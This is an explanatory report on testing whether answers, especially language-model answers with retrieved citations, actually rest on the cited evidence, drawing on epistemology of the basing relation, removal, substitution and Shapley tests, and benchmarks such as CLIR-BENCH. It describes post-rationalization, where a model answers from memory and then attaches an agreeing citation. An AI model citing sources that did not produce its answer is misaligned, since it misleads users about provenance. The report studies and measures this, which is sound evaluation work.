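# Verifying reliance on evidence in tables, documents, graphs and code

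## What is the difference between evidence that supports an answer and evidence the answer rests on?

Verifying reliance on evidence means checking whether a person or computer system reached an answer because of the cited evidence. This differs from checking whether the evidence supports the answer, since evidence can support an answer that came from somewhere else. Philosophers and lawyers have long known this distinction. It has become a practical concern with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because many of them now answer questions from documents retrieved by a search and cite sources in their answers, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

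*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the capital of Germany to show that a document can support an answer that does not rest on it. A user asks a model for the capital, and a search returns two documents. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, and document 2 mentions Berlin's night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1, which supports the answer. But the model had already learned the answer in training. If it answered from memory and then picked a document that agreed, document 1 played no part in producing the answer. A model that had taken the answer from document 1 would give the same answer and citation.

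### Support, reliance and citation

Evidence supports a claim if it gives reason to accept the claim. An answer relies on evidence if the person or system gave that answer because of the evidence.

A reader can tell whether evidence supports a claim by comparing the two. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a test for human annotators, who judge whether an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. The statement need not appear in the source word for word. In one example, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement says the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. A hearer who knows that these three films make up the trilogy can add the figures and affirm that, according to the source, the statement holds.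 The test doesn't check whether the source is true, so a false source can support a false claim. It also doesn't check how the statement came to be written.

Reliance depends on that history, which may leave no trace in the finished text. A language model that doesn't rely on the supplied evidence often relies on parametric knowledge instead, meaning whatever it can answer from its training with no evidence supplied. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) sorts a model's claims into contextual ones, which come from the supplied passages, and parametric ones, which come from memory. A parametric claim may well be correct, but its origin differs from the one a citation suggests.

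A citation is faithful if the cited evidence supports the answer and was a cause of it. This follows Wallat and colleagues' definition for documents, which requires that the model retrieved the document, that the document supports the statement, and that it had a causal effect on the statement. Other researchers use "faithful" for support alone, so a high "answer faithfulness" score may show only that the cited text agrees with the answer, not that the model relied on that text.

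Post-rationalization is reaching an answer without using the evidence and then attaching a citation that supports it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call a citation marker "a promise about provenance". Post-rationalization breaks that promise because the answer didn't come from the cited source, even though the source supports it.

Support and reliance can each be present or absent, which makes four combinations. The two Berlin documents are enough to illustrate them all.

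| | The answer came from the cited document | The answer came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **The document supports the answer** | The model reads in document 1 that Berlin is the capital, answers from it and cites it. This is a faithful citation. | The model answers from parametric knowledge and cites document 1 because it agrees. This is post-rationalization. |
| **The document does not support the answer** | The model takes the praise of Berlin's night-life in document 2 as a sign that Berlin is the capital, and cites document 2. | The model answers from parametric knowledge and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" occurs in it. |

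Wallat and colleagues also call the bottom-right case post-rationalized ("post-rationalized and wrong"), whereas Abbas and colleagues use the word only for citations that support the answer. The narrower sense picks out the harder problem, because an ordinary check of support cannot tell the two cases in the top row apart. It does catch both cases in the bottom row, since anyone who opens document 2 will see that it never names a capital.

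In the bottom-left case, the model reasoned badly, and the evidence it cites supports the answer poorly. But the citation correctly identifies where the answer came from, so a reader who follows it can find the mistake.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between corroborative attribution, which finds a source that supports an output, and contributive attribution, which finds a source that influenced it. These correspond closely to support and reliance, but work on contributive attribution has mostly looked for influential documents in a model's training data, while reliance on evidence concerns material in the model's context when it answers.

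The same difference applies to people's beliefs. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, imagines a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty. She disregards them, tosses a coin, and believes him guilty because it came up heads. Her belief is true and her evidence supports it, but the evidence is not why she believes it. Epistemologists would say she has propositional justification, which requires only good enough reasons for a belief, but lacks doxastic justification, which also requires the right connection between the reasons and the belief. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, trace this distinction to Roderick Firth in 1978. Most epistemologists identify the connection with the basing relation, which holds between a belief and a reason "for which the belief is held", as the Stanford Encyclopedia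 of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* puts it. Epistemologists disagree about what it takes for a belief to be held for a reason.

### When support is enough

Someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany can open document 1 and stop there, but other readers need to know which evidence the answer rests on. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of public companies in the United States. Its *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information "used by the auditor in arriving at the conclusions" behind the audit opinion, so information must be used to count as audit evidence. If an auditor accepts a figure on a manager's word and later files an invoice that happens to match, the invoice supports the figure, but the auditor's conclusion rests on the manager's word. The definition also covers information that contradicts management's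 account, which an auditor looking only for matching documents would tend to miss.

American administrative law sharply distinguishes grounds that could support a decision from grounds the decision rests on. In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it must judge an agency's order on the grounds on which the agency acted. Findings the agency might have made were immaterial, even if they would have justified the order. Courts do not apply this rule to every decision. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons.

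Even the rule for agencies is somewhat unsettled. In an e-cigarette case that reached the Supreme Court, the Food and Drug Administration had failed to consider applicants' marketing plans, and argued that the error was harmless because the plans would not have changed its decision. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) reports that the Court acknowledged some tension between its own precedent on such errors and the statute that governs agency procedure. The agency's argument was about what it would have decided had it considered the plans, which is a different question from what it did consider.

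A reader who opens document 1 gains a reason to believe that Berlin is the capital, regardless of how the model produced its answer. Abbas and colleagues write that a passage has no confirmatory power if it agrees with a claim it did not produce, which seems too strong for a single citation. However, the reader can infer less about the system from such a passage. A model that chooses citations to match a finished answer will usually find a match if there is one, and may pass over a document that disagrees. Ten good citations in a row are therefore little evidence of whether the model would change its answer if the documents changed, which a user who has just uploaded a corrected document needs to know.

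### One answer from four types of evidence

So far the evidence has been text, and nearly all research on citation by language models concerns text. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys this research and classifies what a system can cite as one piece of evidence. In a document, this may be the whole document, a paragraph, a sentence or even a single token (a word or part of one). The usual unit is a passage, the paragraph-sized chunk that a search returns. In a table, it may be the whole table or one cell. A row is also a natural unit when each row records one transaction.

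A graph here is a network of things joined by labelled relations. Its smallest citable piece is an edge, which Schreieder and colleagues call a triple because it consists of a thing, a relation and another thing. Several edges joined end to end make a path. Their classification has no category for code, but an answer could cite either a statement, which is a single instruction in the program, or the program's behaviour, which is what it does when run.

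A small example can take all four forms. The question is what the North depot of some haulage firm spent on repairs, and the answer is 100. As a table, the evidence looks like this:

| Site | Vehicle | Kind | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | van | repair | 40 |
| North | lorry | repair | 60 |
| South | van | repair | 70 |
| North | | fuel | 30 |

As a document, the facts that bear on the question fit into two sentences:

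> The North depot spent 40 on repairs to its van. The North depot spent 60 on repairs to its lorry.

As a graph, they need four edges, which form two paths starting from North:

```
North --operates--> North van   --repair cost--> 40
North --operates--> North lorry --repair cost--> 60
```

As code, they become a list of records and a short function that adds up the costs where the site is North and the kind is repair:

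```python
records = [
    ("North", "van",   "repair", 40),
    ("North", "lorry", "repair", 60),
    ("South", "van",   "repair", 70),
    ("North", None,    "fuel",   30),
]

def north_repairs(records):
    total = 0
    for site, vehicle, kind, cost in records:
        if site == "North" and kind == "repair":
            total += cost
    return total
```

Calling `north_repairs(records)` returns 100.

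Support works in much the same way across forms of evidence. Rashkin and colleagues allowed for sources other than text and applied their test to descriptions of tables. The table and the graph both support the answer that the North depot spent 100 on repairs. In every form, the support comes from two costs, 40 and 60, taken together. It also needs the assumption that there were no other North repairs, which is easier to make when the costs are in a table that looks like a full ledger than when they are in two separate sentences.

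Reliance does not carry over as easily, because the pieces of evidence play different roles. The sentence about the lorry gives a complete fact, but a reader has to join the cell containing 60 to its row and column heading to learn what it means. In the graph, the edge from the lorry to 60 records a cost, and a reader also needs the edge from North to the lorry to know which depot bore it. The line of the function that checks for "North" and "repair" contains no cost, but without that check the function would add every record and return 200. A person can get 100 from the function by reading it and working through the records, or by running it and copying the output, possibly without reading any of the code.

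A careful reader of the table has to look at the South row in order to leave it out. Its 70 isn't part of the sum, but if its first cell read "North", the answer would be 170. It seems defensible to say either that the answer rests on that row or that it rests only on the two rows whose costs make up the total.

The two rows that do not belong in the sum, 70 for the South van and 30 for North fuel, also add up to 100. A clerk or a model could add those rows by mistake, report 100, and cite the two North repair rows. The answer would pass every check of support because the cited rows add up to the same total. The depot is invented, so the answer could not have come from parametric knowledge. An answer can therefore fail to rest on its cited evidence even when it comes entirely from the same table. An auditor who trusted the method would discover the error when the South van's next repair cost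 80 and the reported figure for North rose to 110.

Catching that error earlier requires altering the evidence, for instance by removing a row to see whether the answer changes, or finding another way to learn how the answer was produced. The question throughout the rest of this report is whether "the answer rests on this evidence" means the same thing for a sentence, a table row, a graph path and a line of code, and whether one test can check it in all four.

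## What makes an answer rest on evidence, and how can that be tested?

The clerk who reached 100 by adding the wrong two rows had sound evidence for that figure and cited it. To say that the figure did not rest on the cited rows, we need an account of what it means to rest on evidence. Epistemologists have proposed several accounts of this basing relation, and they mostly agree about ordinary beliefs. Bondy and Carter explain in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* that this is because people mostly adjust their beliefs to what they take to be good reasons, so the reason that causes a belief is usually also the one the believer would endorse. The accounts disagree about odd cases, where a reason causes a belief by accident, seems good to someone but doesn't cause their belief, or has a second reason as a backup. The last case is routine for a language model, which may have ten retrieved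 documents in its context as well as parametric knowledge.

### Causes that count and causes that don't

On the causal account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it, either by starting the belief or by sustaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a sustaining reason to a rope holding up a hanging plant. Philosophers disagree about whether a forgotten source is still the basis of a belief. For example, most people cannot say where they learned that tigers are native to Asia, so whatever taught them caused the belief but no longer sustains it. A model's answer from parametric knowledge is similar, since the training text shaped the model but is no longer available to consult.

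Turri defends the causal account by arguing that reasons make a difference. If you learned that an eyewitness's testimony had no effect on whether a juror believed the defendant guilty, or on how strongly, you would stop calling it the juror's reason. Turri also imagines a master butcher looking at a slab of meat on a scale. The butcher sees that the scale reads 25 pounds, and he can also tell by eye that the slab weighs about that much, but he forms his belief for only one of these reasons. Turri argues that something must explain which reason it was, and that causation can explain it.

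But something can cause a belief without being the evidence the belief rests on. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it was not his evidence for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

The same thing can happen when someone tests a language model by deleting documents. Deleting a long, irrelevant document can change the answer because the relevant document then sits closer to the question. The deleted document did affect the answer, but for reasons unrelated to its content.

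McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, handles the Sylvia case by requiring that a reason directly cause the belief. Seeing Sylvia doesn't qualify because, if the scald is held fixed, whether the man saw her makes no difference to his belief about the leg. Turri doubts that directness is enough. In his example, a random neural malfunction makes Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted directly cause a belief that the Patriots will win twelve games, with no other mental state in between. Wilt's belief about the lettuce is still not his reason for believing that the Patriots will win twelve games.

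Turri's own solution is that a reason must cause a belief in a way that manifests one of the believer's cognitive traits, which are stable dispositions to form beliefs in certain circumstances. When a glass falls from a table and breaks, its breaking manifests its fragility. If someone catches a glass because it is fragile, its fragility helps explain why it stays whole, but its staying whole does not manifest fragility. Wilt has no disposition to draw football forecasts from vegetables. Turri takes manifestation as basic and does not define it, which some readers will find too convenient.

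One changed answer could be a quirk, so it is more useful to test several values. If a tester sets the cost of the North lorry's repair to 75, then 12, then 300, and the reported total is 115, then 52, then 340, by far the best explanation is that the system is disposed to add that figure.

### Lehrer's lawyer

Philosophers still argue about a case that Keith Lehrer published against the causal account in 1971. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's retelling, a lawyer's client has clearly committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, so when they indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth murder, he believes it. He then reexamines the evidence and finds a complicated argument that does show the client is innocent, and he recognizes that it is a good one. But the crimes were grisly, and he badly wants the killer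 of all eight victims to have been found. Because of that wish, the argument could not sustain his belief, and only his faith in the cards does.

Lehrer thought the lawyer knows that his client is innocent. If so, and if knowledge has to rest on good reasons, the lawyer's belief rests on an argument that neither caused it nor sustains it. Alvin Goldman replied that a belief held solely because of the cards is not justified, let alone knowledge. McCain agrees, and adds that philosophers require knowledge to be based on good reasons because cases like this don't look like knowledge. Turri also thinks the lawyer clearly doesn't know, but admits finding no way to argue for this without begging the question.

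Marshall Swain tried to accommodate Lehrer's verdict with a counterfactual account, which lets a belief rest on a reason that would have caused it. Simply imagining the case without the cards gives the wrong result for Swain's purposes, because the lawyer would have gone on believing his client guilty. Swain instead supposes that the actual cause is absent but the person still has both the reason and the belief. A lawyer who believed in his client's innocence without the cards could not have had the overpowering wish, because it would have blocked the belief. Without the wish, the argument would have caused the belief. Swain calls such a reserve cause a pseudo-overdeterminant.

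Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain's account with the example of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length. But if the measurement had not caused her belief about the length, and she had held both beliefs anyway, she could have worked out the length from the period. Swain's account therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the period, which is backwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Swain could rule out the extra inference she would need to get from the period to the length. Turri's objection is simpler, and I think most readers will find it harder to answer.

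If a model takes its answer from the first of ten documents, the tenth may be able to supply the same answer even though it contributed nothing. Similarly, a pitcher who sits in the clubhouse all game makes no difference to the victory, even if he would have pitched and won had the starter been unavailable.

Doxastic accounts support Lehrer's verdict for another reason. On these accounts, a belief rests on a reason if the believer thinks it is a good reason for the belief, whatever caused the belief. The lawyer does think the argument is good. But people can endorse reasons that play no part in their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be very strange if all his other beliefs now rested on his belief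 in God. Turri's Martin thinks he has two good reasons to believe in life elsewhere in the universe, but months on the academic job market have exhausted him, and only one of the reasons affects what he believes. A simple doxastic account wrongly implies that his belief rests on both.

Bondy and Carter defend a stricter version, in which the believer must take *her own belief* in the premise to be a good reason for *her own belief* in the conclusion. They hold that someone who does this has drawn an inference. To avoid the distractions in Lehrer's story, they describe a lawyer whose employers, a group of brain scientists, have made all evidence about her client's guilt causally inert for her. She reasons carefully, sees that the evidence is good, and would let it influence her if she could. Bondy and Carter say that her belief rests on the evidence and is justified, though they leave open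 whether it is knowledge. They challenge causal theorists to explain why a missing causal link should matter if the inference is otherwise normal.

What an answer rests on matters to anyone checking it, because the evidence may change. If a witness turned out to have lied and the argument collapsed, Lehrer's lawyer would go on believing his client innocent until the cards changed. Similarly, the clerk may sincerely think the two North repair rows are a good reason to report 100. A doxastic account could then count the figure as resting on those rows, even though it will be wrong as soon as the South van's repair costs change. This doesn't refute Bondy and Carter, who are concerned with whether a belief is justified. But reliance is a causal notion, and the lawyer relies on the cards rather than the argument.

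### Beliefs with more causes than they need

McCain's example of redundancy is Sally, who has good reasons to believe something and also badly wants it to be true. Either her reasons or her wishful thinking would be enough to make her believe it. On a simple counterfactual view of causation, neither is a cause, because she would still have the belief if only that one were missing, and so the belief has no cause. Turri, who begins his argument for the causal account with the idea that causes make a difference, admits to having no clear intuitions about such examples.

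McCain gets a better result with an interventionist view of causation, drawn mainly from James Woodward. An intervention on something changes it from outside and affects the outcome only through that change. It need not be a human act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* notes, so a search engine that happens to miss a document could serve as well as a tester who deletes it. McCain holds that a belief rests on a set of reasons if it meets these conditions:

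1. Each reason is a direct cause. Changing it would change the belief with everything else held at some setting or other.
2. Each reason is an actual cause. Changing it from its actual state would change the belief while the other causes stay at settings that would not have altered the belief by themselves.
3. The reasons are enough. With every other direct cause switched off, the person would still have the belief.

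If Sally's wishful thinking is removed, she still believes because of her reasons, so condition 2 allows that setting. If her reasons are then removed too, she no longer believes. Her reasons therefore count as a cause, and they are also sufficient on their own. This procedure amounts to a removal test with the rival cause already removed.

A tester can remove rival documents from a language model's input, but no edit to the input can switch off the model's parametric knowledge. One way around this is to ask about invented things, such as the haulage firm's depot.

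Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, objects that evidence is never a direct cause of belief. Evidence first makes something *seem* true to a person, and a disposition then turns that seeming into a belief. If the seeming and the disposition are held fixed, changing the evidence doesn't change the belief. McCain's conditions would then imply that no belief rests on evidence. McCain says that the purpose of an inquiry determines which variables to include, but this is at best a partial answer, because a seeming is a mental state much like those McCain includes.

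McCain accepts a milder consequence. If Sally infers one thing from her evidence and a second thing from the first, her final belief depends on the original evidence but does not strictly rest on it. This matters when testing a model that copies out the two repair costs before adding them. If the tester changes the lorry's row but leaves the copied figures in place, the model may add those figures and still get 100. The tester should hold the other evidence fixed and let the model redo its working.

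### From accounts to tests

Each account suggests a different way to check an answer. The table includes a dispositional account, which Bondy (2017) describes in *Epistemic basing relation*. On this account, a belief rests on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason.

| Account | Does the lawyer's belief rest on the argument? | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|
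| Causal | No | Change the evidence and see whether the answer changes, with a control for accidental effects. |
| Counterfactual (Swain) | Yes | Take away the evidence that produced the answer and see whether the rest would produce it. |
| Doxastic | Yes | Ask which evidence supports the answer. |
| Dispositional | No | Take the evidence away and see whether the answer survives. |
| Interventionist (McCain) | No | Take the evidence away with rival evidence absent, and check that the evidence is enough alone. |

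The match with Swain's account is loose, because Swain imagines that the cause is gone but the belief remains, and no experimenter can remove what produced an answer and force the answer to stay the same. Asking a system for its supporting evidence is easy, but a system that post-rationalizes would pass this test.

The remaining tests share a procedure. The tester chooses which pieces of evidence to change, such as passages or rows, and how to change them, and leaves the rest of the input as it was. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, the tester samples several answers with the change and several without it. Finally, the tester makes a similar change to something irrelevant and subtracts its effect from the effect of the first change. This control partly serves the purpose for which philosophers use the word "non-deviant", because it removes effects that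 come merely from shortening or disturbing the input.

Write $P(y \mid q, E)$ for the share of sampled answers that are $y$ when the system gets question $q$ and evidence $E$. Let $e$ be the piece under test. In a removal test, the score is the drop in the original answer when $e$ goes:

$$\text{Removal}(e) = P(y \mid q, E) - P(y \mid q, E \setminus \{e\})$$

In a substitution test, the tester replaces $e$ with $e'$, which supports a different answer $y'$, and measures how much more often the new answer appears:

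$$\text{Substitution}(e \to e') = P(y' \mid q, E_{e \to e'}) - P(y' \mid q, E)$$

In a sufficiency test, the system gets $e$ and no other evidence. The baseline is the question alone, which allows for guessing and parametric knowledge:

$$\text{Sufficiency}(e) = P(y \mid q, \{e\}) - P(y \mid q, \varnothing)$$

If $c$ is an irrelevant piece of about the same size, the removal score after subtracting the control is

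$$\text{Removal}(e) - \text{Removal}(c) = P(y \mid q, E \setminus \{c\}) - P(y \mid q, E \setminus \{e\})$$

Suppose a model answers 100 in 18 of 20 runs with the full depot table. Without the North lorry row, it answers 100 in only 2 of 20 runs, so the removal score is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Without the North fuel row, which has no bearing on repairs, it answers 100 in 17 of 20 runs, so the control effect is 0.05. Subtracting the control effect from the removal score leaves 0.75.

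The clerk fails the same tests. Without the lorry row, the clerk still adds 70 and 30 and reports 100, so the removal score for that row is 0. Without the fuel row, the supposedly irrelevant control, the clerk reports 70, so the control has an effect of 1. The corrected score is −1, which strongly suggests that the figure came from elsewhere in the table. In the substitution test, if the lorry's repair cost rises from 60 to 75, the right answer becomes 115, but the clerk still reports 100.

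The sufficiency test may not catch the clerk, because anyone who sees only the two cited rows and adds them will get 100. A high sufficiency score shows that the system *can* reach the answer from the cited evidence, but not that it did so when the other rows were there.

Substituting evidence has an advantage over removing it because substitution predicts a specific new answer. A model may refuse to answer when a row is missing, so the tester learns little about how it would have used the row. If the row is changed instead, the model is unlikely to give the predicted answer by accident. However, the tester must know the new correct answer, which is unknown for some questions.

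A model may have relied on a document even if its answer stays the same when the document is removed. Wallat and colleagues propose, as a condition of faithful citation, that if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either give a different statement or reach the same one from other evidence or from memory. A model that read "Berlin" in document 1 may answer "Berlin" from memory once document 1 is removed. The removal score is then 0, even though the original citation was faithful.

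### A measured case from intensive care

*CLIR-BENCH* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied removal and sufficiency tests to hospital records. Its 6,600 multiple-choice questions were built from the records of 500 intensive care stays and cover 11 clinical variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure. The measurements are irregular, with some taken every few minutes and others only a few times over many hours. One question asks for the diastolic blood pressure reading nearest to when systolic pressure was lowest. Each question comes with the measurements that determine the answer and a fixed rule for deriving it, so the experimenters know which evidence a model should use.

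The models received each question in four forms: with the full record, with no record, with only the relevant evidence, and with the full record minus that evidence. Nie and colleagues then compared accuracies:

$$\text{Necessity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{full record}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{evidence removed}}$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \text{Acc}_{\text{evidence only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{question alone}}$$

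These measures follow the removal and sufficiency formulas, except that they count correct answers rather than repetitions of the model's original answer, and average over many questions. If removing the evidence makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, necessity is 0 even though twenty answers changed.

Most model families scored low on both measures. One exception was Qwen3.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, which summarized a patient's condition much better when it had only the relevant evidence and worse when that evidence was missing from the record. Nie and colleagues conclude that the evidence can be useful but that current models often fail to find and use it in the full record.

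They also ran a form of substitution test. They edited the decisive measurements so that the correct answer should change, and measured how often the models' answers changed with it. The average rates were 0.94% for Qwen3.5, 1.12% for Qwen3.6, 0.31% for the time-series model ITFormer, and 1.14% for a group of forecasting models. As a control, they edited measurements that should not affect the answer.

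It is unclear what these figures show about reliance, because the models scored close to chance even on the full record. Every question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Qwen3.6-27B scored 25.01%, the two Qwen3.5 models 25.73% and 26.64%, and the two versions of ITFormer 23.62% and 25.16%. A model that guesses will score about 25% with or without the evidence, so its necessity will be close to 0.

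Different kinds of systems can get similarly low necessity scores. For example, with invented numbers, a system that reads the record well might score 80% with the full record and 30% without the evidence, for a necessity of 50 points. A system that knows the answers from training might score 80% and 79%, for a necessity of 1, and a guesser might score 25% both times, for a necessity of 0. The last two can be distinguished only by their accuracies. The best model on the benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini, reached 50.15%, so a low necessity score would be much more informative for a model like that than for the Qwen models.

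Nie and colleagues also asked the models to name the evidence for their answers, which is closer to a doxastic test. They count an answer as "faithful" if it is correct and the named evidence matches the annotated evidence with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 0.5. Far fewer answers were faithful than were correct. "Faithful" here means that the model can point to the right measurements, which it could do without having relied on them.

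The benchmark also shows why a test of reliance needs a control. In one set of trials, Nie and colleagues deleted measurements but kept all the relevant evidence. The forecasting models still switched their answers in 54.6% of the grouped examples, and Qwen3.6 did so in 32.2%. A tester who deleted the relevant measurements and saw a third of Qwen3.6's answers change could therefore mistake this for a sign of reliance, even though deleting irrelevant measurements changes about as many.

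### Two passages that each state the answer

Redundant evidence causes trouble even for a system that answers perfectly. Suppose a search returns two passages, each of which states the answer, and the model always answers correctly if it has at least one of them and never if it has neither. Write $v$ for its success rate with a given set of passages:

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=1,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1$$

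The model still answers correctly when passage 1 is removed and only passage 2 remains, so the removal score for passage 1 is $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}) = 1 - 1 = 0$. Passage 2 also scores 0. Anyone who added up the scores would conclude that the answer rests on neither passage, even though the model no longer answers correctly when both are removed.

Shapley values avoid that result. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members, and the economist Lloyd Shapley gave them their name. Add the pieces of evidence one at a time, note how much each raises the success rate when it arrives, and average over every possible order. For $n$ pieces in a set $N$, this gives piece $i$ the value

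$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Two passages can be added in only two orders. Whichever passage comes first raises the success rate from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each passage therefore gets a credit of 1 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of one half. The two halves add up to 1, the difference in success rate between having both passages and having neither.

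A removal score of 0 means that removing this passage does not change the answer as long as the other is present. The Shapley value of one half is the passage's average effect on the answer across all the orders in which the passages could be added. It does not mean that half the answer came from passage 1, or that there is an even chance the model used it. The value also depends on which other passages the search returned. If ten passages all state the answer, each gets one tenth, even if the model used only the first.

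One half can also describe a quite different situation. The depot question needs both North repair rows, and neither is enough alone. With only those two rows as the pieces, each gets a Shapley value of one half again, because whichever arrives second makes the whole difference. Removal and sufficiency scores tell the cases apart:

| Situation | Removal, each piece | Sufficiency, each piece | Shapley value, each piece |
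|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages, each enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Two rows, both needed | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Two passages, and the model already knows the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can't tell from any of these numbers which passage the model used. One reader might start with passage 1 and stop on finding the answer, another might do the same starting with passage 2, and a third might always read both. All three succeed when given at least one of the passages and fail when given neither, so $v$ and every score calculated from it are the same for all three. McCain's conditions don't distinguish them either if the only variables are the two passages and the answer, because both passages then count as bases for all three readers. Telling the readers apart requires a variable for what each one read.

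Substitution can help here. If we change passage 1 so that it gives a different answer, the first reader will report the new answer and the second will report the old one. But the change also makes the passages contradict each other, and the third reader has to resolve that contradiction. Even if this reader sides with passage 2, passage 1 may still have played a part when the passages agreed.

A tester can find out whether the answer rests on the *pair* by removing both passages together, which gives a score of $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\varnothing) = 1$. But it is hard to know which pieces to group. Ten documents have 1,024 possible subsets, and each needs several sampled answers, so testers usually have to guess which documents are redundant or try only some of the subsets.

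### What a change in the answer leaves open

All these tests compare inputs with outputs, so they can show that an answer depends on a piece of evidence but not how the system used it, just as success rates could not distinguish the three readers. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their test, which inserts extra text into irrelevant documents to see whether the model cites them. The test assumes that the insertion does not change which text the model attends to or generates its answer from. They write that checking this assumption would require investigating the model's internal states while it answers.

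An answer can also depend on the evidence in the wrong way. Flowerree describes Chet, an employer who judges that an applicant called Trayvon has a poor file. The judgement is correct and comes from reading the file, but Chet, unaware of his own racism, would have judged the same file differently under a name he took to be white. If a tester replaced the weak file with a strong one, Chet's opinion might well improve, and he would then pass a substitution test. To find the problem, the tester would have to change the name and keep the qualifications the same. A test score therefore holds only for the kinds of change the tester tried.

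Altering evidence to test whether an answer depends on it can make the evidence look damaged or suspicious. If a row is removed from a ledger, the printed total no longer matches. A document that puts the German government in Hamburg contradicts most of what a model has learned about the subject, so the model may treat it as a joke or a mistake, even if it would have relied on an ordinary document. The answer then shows how the system handles damaged or suspicious evidence, which may differ from how it handles the evidence it normally gets.

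Changing the input can lower accuracy even when every fact stays in place. When Nie and colleagues shuffled the measurements but kept each one's time stamp, accuracy on the summarization task fell by 15.7%. Intensive care records do not normally arrive in scrambled order, so the unfamiliar order may have contributed to the drop. A control that disturbs the input to the same degree can remove some of this effect, but only if both altered inputs are about equally unusual for the system. A heart-rate reading missing from a quiet hour, for example, is less conspicuous than one missing from the middle of a crisis.

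## How is reliance on documents tested?

Evaluators usually check a citation by judging whether the cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. People can do this by reading both, as Rashkin and colleagues' annotators did, but large evaluations mostly use an entailment model, a language model trained to estimate how likely one text is to follow from another. Evaluators give it the passage and the sentence, and count the citation as correct if the estimate is high enough.

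The resulting score depends on which words carry citations. Wallat and colleagues describe a question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer had citations on "novel" and "the choice", which add nothing to the question, but none on "three months". Many citations like the first two can distort the average score.

Even a perfect entailment model would measure only whether a passage supports a claim, so it catches a claim made from memory only if the passage contradicts it or leaves it out. In a medical example from *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026), a model recommended the right diabetes drug, then added from memory that the drug had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% cut in those events and a 38% cut in cardiovascular deaths. An entailment check would flag the claim because the one guideline the model had retrieved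 didn't contain that figure. If the model had remembered something the guideline did contain, the claim would have passed.

Abbas and colleagues measured how well entailment models detect claims that the answering model remembered rather than took from the retrieved passages. They changed a value in the passages, usually a date, and asked each question again. They labelled a claim parametric if the answering model kept the original value and contextual if it gave the new one. They then measured how often an entailment score ranks a random parametric claim as more suspect than a random contextual one, where 0.5 is chance. Across six models, the results ranged from 0.45 to 0.55, and no result differed reliably from chance.

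They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its memory. That doesn't fit their experiment, because the edit had removed the remembered value from every passage. On one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in 0 of 35 parametric cases, yet the entailment model gave those claims a higher average score (0.329) than the contextual ones (0.214). The entailment model therefore failed to detect the changed date, so its scores did not measure support. The argument against using support as a sign of reliance depends on ordinary passages, where memory and the source usually agree.

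### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues published the first widely used test of citation faithfulness in December 2024. Of the three parts of their definition (retrieval, support and causal effect), they doubt that any single test can establish the last, so they propose conditions that a faithful citation should meet. One is that adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. Their planting test checks this condition:

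1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages, with citations.
2. The tester copies a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", and adds them to the end of another passage.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its context.
4. The tester checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

The copied words average two to four tokens and contain no fact by themselves, so Wallat and colleagues take a citation of the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization. They tested Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents, on questions people typed into a search engine. When the altered passage was a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had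 cited for something else.

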